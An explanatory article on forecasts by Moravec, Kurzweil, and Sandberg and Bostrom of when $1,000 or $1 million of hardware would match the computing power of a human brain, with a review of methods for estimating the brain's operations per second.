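# Forecasts that a $1,000 computer will match a brain or another named benchmark by a given year

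## What do these forecasts claim, and who made them?

A $1,000 forecast predicts the year in which $1,000 will buy a computer as fast as a named benchmark, most often a human brain. Writers on robotics and artificial intelligence have published such forecasts since the late 1980s. The best known come from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, made the same kind of forecast for a budget of $1 million.

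The reference point is what the computer has to match. It can be the brain of an insect, a mouse or a person, the brains of all humanity together, a famous machine or a particular AI model. Hardware parity is the moment when $1,000 of hardware reaches the computing speed that the forecaster assigned to the reference point. The term refers only to speed, not to what anyone could get the machine to do.

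### One forecast and its parts

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that home computers would have the processing power of a human brain before 2030. To calculate the year, he needed a computing speed equivalent to the brain's (C), which he estimated at 100 million MIPS by scaling up from the retina. He also needed the computing speed that $1,000 bought when he wrote (P0) and the number of years that speed took to double (T). The speed a given sum buys is called price-performance, and T is its doubling time.

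MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two whole numbers or fetching a value from memory. MIPS was the usual measure for general-purpose processors in the 1990s. Moravec's 100 million MIPS is 10^14, or 100 trillion, instructions per second. More recent work mostly uses FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which counts arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Kurzweil uses calculations per second (cps). Some researchers prefer TEPS, traversed edges per second, which measures how fast a system moves information between its parts rather than how fast it does arithmetic.

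There is no exact conversion between these units, because different programs mix different kinds of operation. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, an article for the research project AI Impacts, used a rule that Sandberg and Bostrom had derived from real computers, in which millions of FLOP/s equal about 2.3 times MIPS raised to the power 0.89. This rule converts Moravec's estimate for the brain to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is about a third of his figure in instructions per second. That difference matters little in these forecasts, because their inputs differ by factors of a thousand or more.

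The date follows from C, P0 and T by a short calculation. After n doublings, $1,000 buys P0 × 2^n. Parity comes when that product equals C, so n is the base-2 logarithm of C / P0, which is simply the number of times P0 has to double to reach C. Each doubling takes T years, hence:

year = start year + T × log2(C / P0)

For Moravec's forecast, C is 100 million MIPS, but the starting value is less certain. He put the power available to an individual AI program in 1998 at 500 MIPS, which can serve as a generous estimate for a $1,000 machine. *Power and Presence* (1998), a web page that accompanied his book of that year, lists personal computers at 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and a little over 100 in 1997, and the ones that AI researchers used cost a few thousand dollars. Reaching 100 million MIPS requires a 200,000-fold increase from 500 MIPS, or 17.6 doublings, and a million-fold increase from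 100 MIPS, or 19.9 doublings.

Moravec's own history of the industry supplies three candidates for T. Computers doubled in capacity every two years for some decades after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. The formula then gives these years:

| Doubling time | Starting from 500 MIPS in 1998 | Starting from 100 MIPS in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 | 2017 |
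| 18 months | 2024 | 2027 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2037 |

Changing the assumed doubling time moves the forecast date by 17 to 20 years, while changing the starting machine moves it by one to four. Moravec wrote that "at the present rate" suitable computers would appear in the 2020s. By his own account, that rate was one doubling a year, which leads to 2016. His more cautious forecast of the 2020s fits an average doubling time of roughly 15 to 22 months, so he either allowed for some slowing or read the date off a longer stretch of the trend.

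Moravec held about the same view two years later in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). He estimated that the personal computers of 1999 were a million times too weak to do the job of a human brain, and that progress at the current pace would close the gap in another two or three decades. A millionfold gap is 20 doublings, which take 20 years at one a year and 30 years at one every 18 months. By 2009 he had moved the date later. Grace quotes him as writing that cost reductions had slowed since 1990, that a home computer offered about 10,000 MIPS, and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. The remaining factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, which implies one every 18 to 27 months.

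Moravec also estimated the brain's memory, which most later versions of the forecast leave out. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. If each one stores about a byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS in his speed estimate, the same ratio he found in ordinary computers through most of their history, and he took the agreement as support for that estimate. Because the formula covers only speed, a machine that met the speed target with a hundredth of the memory would count as matching the brain, even though it would fall short of what Moravec specified.

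### Why $1,000?

In 1998 the largest experimental supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and could do a few million MIPS. Moravec noted that this was within a factor of a hundred of his figure for the brain, and he expected their successors a decade later to be more than powerful enough. He thought that date was irrelevant, because nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what any person can do when it could run physical simulations that have no cheaper substitute. He argued that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, and he suggested that this would happen when their "brains" cost $1,000.

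The premise is reasonable, but it does not lead to $1,000. Grace calculated that a $1,000 computer doing useful work 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, while the work could earn several hundred times as much. A machine that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid around $50 an hour should be worth something like $1 million. On that reckoning, somebody would buy the hardware long before it fell to Moravec's price. A $1 million budget buys a thousand times as much computer as $1,000 does, or about ten doublings. It therefore brings the date forward by ten times the doubling time T, which is ten years at one doubling a year or twenty years at one every two years.

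Part of the disagreement may come from Moravec's focus on robots. He built robots and imagined large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, learning skills and passing them on to many robots with modest processors. A household robot does need a cheap processor, but $1,000 is much too low a threshold for the first economically useful machine. The figure is best read as a convention that places the forecast in the mass market.

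### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil adopted the $1,000 measure and gave more dates. He estimated that the human brain performs 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second, multiplying the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and the speed of each connection. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, which was in instructions per second.

His chart plots calculations per second per $1,000 against the years of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Horizontal lines mark the speeds he assigned to one insect brain, one mouse brain, one human brain and all human brains together. A curve runs through past machines and continues into the future, and the year in which it crosses a line is the forecast for that benchmark. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so equal steps upward are equal multiplications and a constant doubling time would appear as a straight line.

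Kurzweil reported in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar, plotted for 49 calculators and computers, curved upward rather than following a straight line. It had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Moravec had found the same upward curve in his own chart of 150 machines. The two findings are not fully independent, because the source list for the 2005 version of Kurzweil's chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes Moravec's table of computers.

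Kurzweil offered a small model to explain the bend. Suppose that the speed a dollar buys is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to the speed available for designing the next generation. Those two assumptions give ordinary exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time. He then added that spending on computing also grows exponentially, so that knowledge accumulates in proportion to spending multiplied by speed. Now the growth rate itself rises exponentially. (The last line of his algebra, taken literally, has the square of time in the exponent, which bends less sharply than that, but the equations he began with do lead to the double exponential he wanted.) The formula that he fitted to the historical machines is, slightly tidied:

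cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11)

The curve gives a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second for 1900 and about 2.5 billion for 2000. It crosses 2 × 10^16, his figure for one brain, late in 2023. He multiplied that figure by ten billion people to get 2 × 10^26 for all of humanity, a level the curve passes in 2049. He listed 2023 and 2049 as the dates for $1,000, and 2037 and 2059 as the years when one cent would buy the same amounts.

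The formula also implies a doubling time for every year, though he did not list these. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049. If it had stayed at 14 months after 2000, the curve would reach one brain around 2028 and all human brains around 2068. Assuming ever-faster growth therefore makes the one-brain forecast about four years earlier and the all-brains forecast about eighteen years earlier.

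Kurzweil also states in a note to his model that, from 2000 onward, he assumed a different kind of calculation, the simple operation at a connection in a neural network (a program loosely modelled on nerve cells). He judged these operations to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of a conventional processor, a difference he considered equivalent to about six years of progress. His curve from 2000 onward therefore measures a different quantity from the speed of an ordinary desktop processor.

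Kurzweil asked for 200 times as much computing as Moravec but arrived at a similar date because he assumed faster growth. Their starting points were close. Moravec's 500 MIPS of 1998, doubled twice, makes 2 billion instructions per second in 2000, compared with 2.5 billion on Kurzweil's curve. Kurzweil's curve reaches Moravec's target of 10^14 around 2016 or 2017, years before the decade that Moravec named.

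### Which year, and how many dollars?

Kurzweil's dates vary a little between texts and even within one. In the 2001 essay, the model gives 2023 for one human brain, but Kurzweil also writes that personal computers will reach that level "by around 2020". He then predicts that $1,000 of computing will match about a thousand human brains by 2030 and all human brains by 2050. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he kept 2020 for one brain but moved the date for all human brains to 2055, adding that he might be off by a year or two.

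Kurzweil's forecasts also vary in the price of the computer. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, has a chapter set in 2019, and *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a critical blog post, quotes page 203 as equating the brain with "a $4,000 computing device (in 1999 dollars)". Another critical review, *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong*, points out that the book gives $4,000 in the text and $1,000 in the timeline. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* reported the $1,000 figure when the book came out, and Kurzweil used $1,000 himself in 2001 and 2008.

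Quadrupling the budget is equivalent to two doublings of price-performance, so the choice of budget shifts the forecast date by two years if price-performance doubles yearly, or by three if it doubles every 18 months. This shift is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it matters when checking the forecast against 2019 retail prices. Inflation also affects that comparison. According to the blog post, $4,000 in 1999 was equivalent to about $6,000 two decades later, which would make $1,000 in 1999 equivalent to about $1,500.

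By 2005 Kurzweil had also lowered the target. Grace quotes his book of that year, *The Singularity Is Near*, as saying that 10^16 calculations per second would suffice for a "functional emulation of human intelligence". That is half his earlier number, which puts the target one doubling closer. In the 2008 article, which refers readers to that book for the full argument, he went back to 2 × 10^16. The publisher of his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, promotes it with a different date, 2029, which the 1999 and 2005 books gave for computers reaching human-level intelligence. That date is a prediction about ability and does not follow from the curve.

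### Sandberg and Bostrom's range

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing power needed to run a working copy of a particular brain, which depends on how much biological detail the copy has to include. Grace reproduces their results for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop considered most plausible. The least demanding level represents the brain as a network of neurons that send each other pulses, and needs 10^18 FLOP/s. A model that includes the cells' electrical behaviour needs 10^22 FLOP/s. One that also includes their chemistry (the "metabolome", the set of small molecules that take part in metabolism) needs 10^25 FLOP/s.

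For each level they made two estimates of the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough hardware. Extrapolating the price of supercomputers gave 2019, 2033 and 2044. Extrapolating the price of commodity computers, the kind sold in shops, gave 2042, 2068 and 2087. Both series use the same assumptions about the brain, but their dates differ by 23 years for the simplest model and 43 years for the most detailed.

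The supercomputer and commodity series imply different doubling times. Going from 10^18 to 10^25 takes 23.3 doublings. The supercomputer series covers them in 25 years, or one doubling every 13 months, while the commodity series takes 45 years, or one every 23 months.

Comparing these dates with Kurzweil's requires cutting the budget from $1 million to $1,000, which adds ten doublings. At the commodity rate, that moves the date for the simplest emulation from 2042 to about 2061. The faster series would give about 2030, but it tracks supercomputer prices, which are a doubtful guide to what a household can buy.

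The main forecasts look like this side by side:

| Forecast | Sum | Reference point | Assigned speed | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | $1,000 | One human brain | 100 million MIPS | 2020s; "before 2030" |
| Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, 1999 | $1,000 or $4,000, in 1999 dollars | One human brain | 2 × 10^16 cps | 2019 |
| Kurzweil, essay of 2001 | $1,000 | One human brain | 2 × 10^16 cps | 2023 in the model; around 2020 in the prose |
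| Kurzweil, essay of 2001 | $1,000 | All human brains | 2 × 10^26 cps | 2049 in the model; 2050 in the prose |
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near*, 2005 | $1,000 | One human brain | 10^16 cps | Around 2020 |
| Kurzweil in Scientific American, 2008 | $1,000 | One human brain | 2 × 10^16 cps | Around 2020 |
| Kurzweil in Scientific American, 2008 | $1,000 | All human brains | Not stated | 2055 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | $1 million | Emulation, pulses between neurons | 10^18 FLOP/s | 2019 or 2042 |
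| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | $1 million | Emulation, electrical detail | 10^22 FLOP/s | 2033 or 2068 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | $1 million | Emulation, chemical detail | 10^25 FLOP/s | 2044 or 2087 |

The speeds assigned to the brain range from about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, if Grace's conversion of Moravec's figure holds, to 10^25 FLOP/s. The forecasters were estimating different things. Moravec estimated how much computing an efficient program would need to do what the brain does, while Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much it would take to copy how the brain does it.

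### Hardware and intelligence

Kurzweil, at least in his more careful statements, distinguished the date when $1,000 of hardware would match a brain from the date when machines would think, though critics and admirers often read the first as the second. In a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, reproduced in a forum post titled *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?*, he wrote that $1,000 of computation would have the hardware capability to emulate a brain by 2020 and that the software would take until around 2030. In Scientific American he called processing power a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence and ranked the software as more important. He expected engineers to get that software chiefly by scanning the brain and copying its methods, and to have largely mastered it by 2029. A reader could therefore accept either date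 and reject the other without contradiction.

Moravec argued that AI performance improves as fast as researchers get access to faster machines, and he supported this with a history of the field. In his account, the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because budgets per machine shrank as fast as computers improved, and the field seemed to stand still. After 1990 that power doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles. Even so, he did not expect a thinking robot in the year that computers matched the brain's power. He predicted a series of robot generations, starting around 2010 with 5,000 MIPS machines that had roughly the mind of a lizard, followed by mouse-like robots at 100,000 MIPS and monkey-like ones at 5 million.

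Moravec expected a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being in 2040. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, a post on the website of a group that promotes nanotechnology, compared this date with Kurzweil's date of 2020. It favoured Kurzweil's schedule for the hardware and said the software would probably arrive before 2029. But the two dates are for different machines, a $1,000 computer in Kurzweil's case and a robot that can do what a person does in Moravec's. Moravec expected the computer in the 2020s, within a decade of Kurzweil's date.

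## How much computing is a brain worth?

A brain doesn't execute instructions or do floating-point arithmetic, so its speed can't be measured in MIPS or FLOP/s. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, thought that neither unit suited the brain and suggested counting synapse operations per second. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) treats any FLOP/s figure for a brain as a translation between systems that work on very different principles.

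Forecasters are therefore estimating how many operations per second a computer would need to run software that does the brain's job. The answer depends greatly on the software and on the job. In his 1998 paper, Moravec estimated that a computer would need 100 million MIPS to imitate a human being, whereas a human being doing general-purpose calculations manages less than a millionth of a MIPS. Those two ratings of the same brain differ by 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

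### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec got his 100 million MIPS from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it better than most of the brain, and robotics researchers had written programs that do something similar. The human retina has about 100 million neurons and sends its results to the brain along the million fibres of the optic nerve. In Moravec's account, each fibre reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Hence:

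1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

Hans Moravec estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. He multiplied his figure of 1,000 MIPS for the retina by 100,000 to get 100 million MIPS for the brain, and claimed that the chess computer Deep Blue also supported this estimate.

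Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is much less certain than the retina figure itself. Moravec's measurements do not quite produce the factor of 100,000. In 1998 he described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes the brain at least 30,000 times as large. In 2000 he described it as two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, which gives a factor of 40,000 to 50,000.

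Scaling by the number of neurons makes a bigger difference. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, only 1,000 times as many as the retina, so the estimate falls to 1 million MIPS. Moravec's figures imply 10 instructions per second for each neuron in the retina and 1,000 for each neuron in the brain. The retina calculation doesn't account for that hundredfold difference.

By 2000 Moravec was calling the step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". He had also changed the inputs, now allowing a few hundred instructions for each of ten million detections per second. That comes to several thousand MIPS, although he described it as "over 1,000". His total for the brain stayed at almost 100 million MIPS.

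The fullest review of these estimates is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy in consultation with more than 30 experts. It treats the retina method as one case of a "functional method", which takes the computation a computer uses to imitate part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives scaling factors from 1,000 to 1 million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Applied to Moravec's estimate for the retina, these factors put the brain between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations per second.

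Carlsmith's other objection was that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It can anticipate movement, signal that an expected stimulus is missing, and adapt to changes in light. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the output of the retina's nerve cells, and he estimated, with little confidence, that a full-sized version would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. That is at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the same tissue, and scaling it to a whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. He gave these numbers little weight because nobody has shown that the task needs such large networks. The retina is also more specialised than the rest of the brain and changes less with experience.

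Estimates based on other parts of the brain have been lower. Kurzweil's 2005 book, as quoted by Carlsmith, scales up from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which needed about 10^8 calculations per second. That is 10,000 per neuron, or 10^15 for 100 billion neurons. Kurzweil got 10^14 from a model of how the auditory system locates sounds.

The brain can also be compared with image-recognition networks. One of them, EfficientNet-B2, uses about 10^9 operations to classify a picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten pictures a second that a person can recognise. Carlsmith estimated that the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. If the visual cortex only classified pictures, scaling up by its share of neurons would give just 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But the visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction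 and learning, and the networks available in 2020 made mistakes that people do not make. Carlsmith took such comparisons as weak evidence that his own range, described below, is not much too low.

### Counting signals at synapses

Kurzweil's main figure comes from counting connections. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its fibre to the synapses, where it makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Kurzweil assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at every connection:

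10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Carlsmith found that this was the most common approach in the literature. He lists Merkle, Bostrom, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas and the physicist Max Tegmark among those who used it, and they disagree mainly about the inputs.

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 operations |
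| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 10^14 bits |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 10^17 operations, at 5 bits per signal |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 calculations |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 FLOP |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.1 to 1 | 10^13 to 10^15 signals |

The assumed rates differ by a factor of 2,000. Kurzweil's 200 per second seems to be a maximum, since his 2005 book gives a neuron's reset time as five milliseconds, which allows at most 200 firings a second. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10. Even those may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

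Carlsmith based his estimate of the average firing rate mainly on the brain's energy supply, because every spike uses energy. He cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Lennie got 0.94 when he used assumptions that all underestimate the energy per spike. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 would use more than the whole body does. At Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1, Kurzweil's 10^14 connections would carry 10^13 to 10^14 signals per second. That is 200 to 2,000 times lower than Kurzweil's estimate, a difference of 8 to 11 doublings of price-performance.

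How many operations each signal requires is also an open question. In the simplest model, a spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations so that the model could follow how that effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. A program might also update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, it would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spikes that arrive.

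Kurzweil gave 10^19 calculations per second as an upper limit for simulating a particular personality, allowing 1,000 calculations per signal for processing in a neuron's branches. Dettmers (2015) argued that counting spikes misses most of the brain's computation, because proteins and local voltages process information even in neurons that do not fire. Carlsmith reports Dettmers's total as about 10^21 FLOP/s.

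Several authors arrive near 10^16 using the same method, so their agreement doesn't confirm the figure. As Carlsmith points out, if the method is wrong, none of their estimates is a good guide.

### Simulating the biology

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates are for emulation.

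For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of things to keep track of by the operations per update and the updates per second. Six of their levels show how quickly the total grows:

| What the model keeps track of | Number of items | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 100 | 10^15 |
| Single neurons and their spikes | 10^15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 |
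| Voltages in small sections of each neuron | 10^15 sections | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Small molecules of metabolism | 10^18 concentrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^27 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The second row does not multiply out. Its inputs give 10^19, ten times the published figure, and Carlsmith also noticed the inconsistency.

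Two early simulations provide a rough check. Sandberg and Bostrom describe one that Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues ran on an IBM supercomputer with a nominal speed of 11.5 trillion FLOP/s. It modeled 22 million neurons, each divided into six sections, and 11 billion synapses, and it took 5,942 seconds to compute one second of brain activity. That is about 6 million operations per synapse for each simulated second. At that rate, simulating 10^15 synapses in real time would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, close to the 10^22 in the table. In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors running at 3 GHz. One second took 50 days, or about 3.5 × 10^17 processor cycles, a little under the 10^18 for single neurons and their spikes. The simulations show how much computing researchers used for a given amount of detail. Neither did anything a brain does, so they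 don't establish how much detail is necessary.

Which biological details a faithful emulation needs remains a central, unresolved question, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who list the roles of particular proteins and of non-neuronal cells among the unknowns. Going from the electrical to the metabolic level alone multiplies the computing required by 1,000.

AI Impacts (2015) found published estimates of the brain's computing power ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s and warned that some did not look credible. Reviewers also disagree about what some authors estimated. Sandberg and Bostrom list Jack Tuszynski's calculation from microtubules, protein filaments inside cells, as 10^28 FLOP/s and Paul Thagard's estimate from the number of proteins as 10^23. Carlsmith lists both as 10^21.

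### An amount that would be enough

Carlsmith argues that figures for imagined programs can still tell us something about the brain, as long as the programs are possible. He compares the problem to building a bridge when the only example is an old one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to cross the river, though a better design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, it has no clear equivalent in bricks, but one can still work out how many bricks would do the same work.

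He therefore looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can perform. This avoids having to find either the brain's true speed or the minimum that would be enough, which nobody knows how to derive. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 of computation "will equal" the brain's 20 million billion calculations per second. In a Computerworld interview that the German magazine Computerwoche carried, he made a claim that is easier to defend, that 10^16 is "sufficient" to emulate all the brain's regions.

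Carlsmith gave most weight to what he called the mechanistic method, a more careful version of synapse counting. It starts from the idea that whatever happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals that the cell sends to others. A model that gets the signals right can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. He then budgeted for two things:

- **Signals at synapses.** There are 10^13 to 10^15 per second. At 1 to 100 operations each, they cost 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
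- **Each neuron's "decision" to fire.** With 10^11 neurons at 100 to 1 million FLOP/s each, this also costs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

He thought learning would probably fit within the same range, partly because many of its processes are slow, but he called it a significant source of uncertainty. He expected other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue, to add little because they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

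Carlsmith's third method, the limit method, uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computing. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Sandberg, using a lower minimum energy, got 1.6 × 10^22. Converting this limit to FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many erasures correspond to one operation, and Carlsmith did not consider the method conclusive. His fourth method, which he discussed only briefly, starts from communication within the brain.

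Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These are his personal estimates, and he acknowledged that the experts he spoke to were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards lower requirements. If every neuron needed as much computing as one neural-network model of a single neuron uses, the brain would need about 10^21 FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so modelling each one may be wasteful. Carlsmith found the arguments for smaller numbers more convincing overall, though he noted that it is easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

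Most later authors have adopted his number or adjusted it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from the same figure but multiplies it by 10 to 100, on the grounds that the brain is very efficient. Its central value for the hardest tasks is 10^24 operations a year, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, with a hundredfold uncertainty in each direction. That adjustment makes sense for a model of what real AI systems will need, rather than what would be enough in principle. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17, and explains the spread by saying the question "has no canonical answer". It treats the brain as a convenient unit and does not claim that 10^16 FLOP/s would reproduce a mind.

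*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher estimate of between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The range equals 86 billion neurons times 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike times 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. Like Kurzweil's calculation, this one uses the fastest rate at which a neuron can physically fire. At one spike per second, the same formula gives about 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

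### Communication and storage

Besides doing arithmetic, a computer has to store information and move it between its parts. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* argues that communication may be a better basis for comparing computers with brains. The brain uses much of its energy and mass to send signals, communication tends to limit large computers before arithmetic does, and spikes are easier to count than "operations".

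The TEPS benchmark measures how fast a computer can search a large random network by following its links. AI Impacts applied it to the brain by counting each spike that reaches a synapse as one link followed. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain scores between 18 trillion and 640 trillion TEPS. The fastest machine on the list in November 2014, the Sequoia supercomputer, scored about 23 trillion, which is within the brain's range.

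The comparison is rough because it leaves out communication within a neuron and treats following a link as equivalent to a spike. The benchmark's networks have about 32 links per node, compared with several thousand per neuron, though AI Impacts expected this to make only a small difference. The estimate is not independent of synapse counting, because both methods multiply the same two quantities.

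AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* put 2015-era prices on all three measures:

| Measure | One human brain | Price per unit | Price of one brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 10 to 100 terabytes | $30 per terabyte | $300 to $3,000 |
| Communication | 18 to 640 trillion TEPS | $11,000 per billion TEPS | $200 million to $7 billion |
| Arithmetic | 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s | $3 per billion FLOP/s | $100,000 to $3 × 10^16 |

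Storage costing $1,000 was already enough for a brain at the lower end of the range, but the price of communication still had to fall by a factor of at least 200,000. The price of arithmetic had to fall by a factor of between 100 and 30 trillion, because the range runs from Moravec's efficient program to Sandberg and Bostrom's metabolic model.

A machine bought for its TEPS also delivers FLOP/s, so these prices should not be added together. The price of matching a brain depends on whichever requirement needs the more expensive machine. In a small sample of computers, AI Impacts found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, or roughly 600 arithmetic operations for each link followed. At that ratio, a machine with a brain's worth of communication would have about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the arithmetic might therefore still need a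 machine ten or more times as fast to handle the communication. Carlsmith's estimates assume adequate memory and communication, and he warned against using them to judge whether any actual computer could perform a brain's tasks.

The storage row is optimistic because it uses disk prices, while a program that runs at the speed of a brain needs much of its data in fast working memory. The program may also need more storage than the table allows. Estimates of what a synapse stores range from a quarter of a bit to about five bits, but Sandberg and Bostrom allowed eight bytes per connection in their model of individual neurons, partly to record which cells each connection joins. That comes to 8,000 terabytes, at least 80 times the amount in the table. Izhikevich could not store the 10^15 connections in his simulation and had to regenerate them at every step. Zanichelli and colleagues report that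 memory capacity and the links between processors are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power.

### Insects and mice

The animal benchmarks on these charts are fractions of the human figure. In the book chapter *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), Moravec divided 100 million MIPS by 100 billion neurons to get 1,000 instructions per second per neuron. A housefly has about 100,000 neurons, so it gets 100 MIPS. Kurzweil's assumptions of 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second would give the fly 2 × 10^10 calculations per second, again 200 times Moravec's figure.

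Moravec warned that 1,000 instructions per second were probably too few to simulate an actual neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He meant the figure for efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time. A fly has only about a hundred groups of that size, and he described insect nervous systems as wired from birth, with a special function for each neuron. Simulating neurons in groups makes the human figure plausible, but it may not work for a fly.

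Estimates for larger animals depend on whether they are scaled by the weight of neural tissue or the number of synapses. Moravec used weight for the rat and estimated 50,000 MIPS for its one gram of neural tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom used synapses, giving a macaque 14 percent of the human number, a cat 3 percent, a rat 0.26 percent and a mouse 0.1 percent. Applied to Moravec's human estimate of 100 million MIPS, those shares would give the rat 260,000 MIPS, about five times his own figure, and the mouse 100,000, the amount he expected a mouse-like robot to need. If computing needs scale with synapses, computers would match a mouse about ten doublings before they match a person, whichever human estimate is used.

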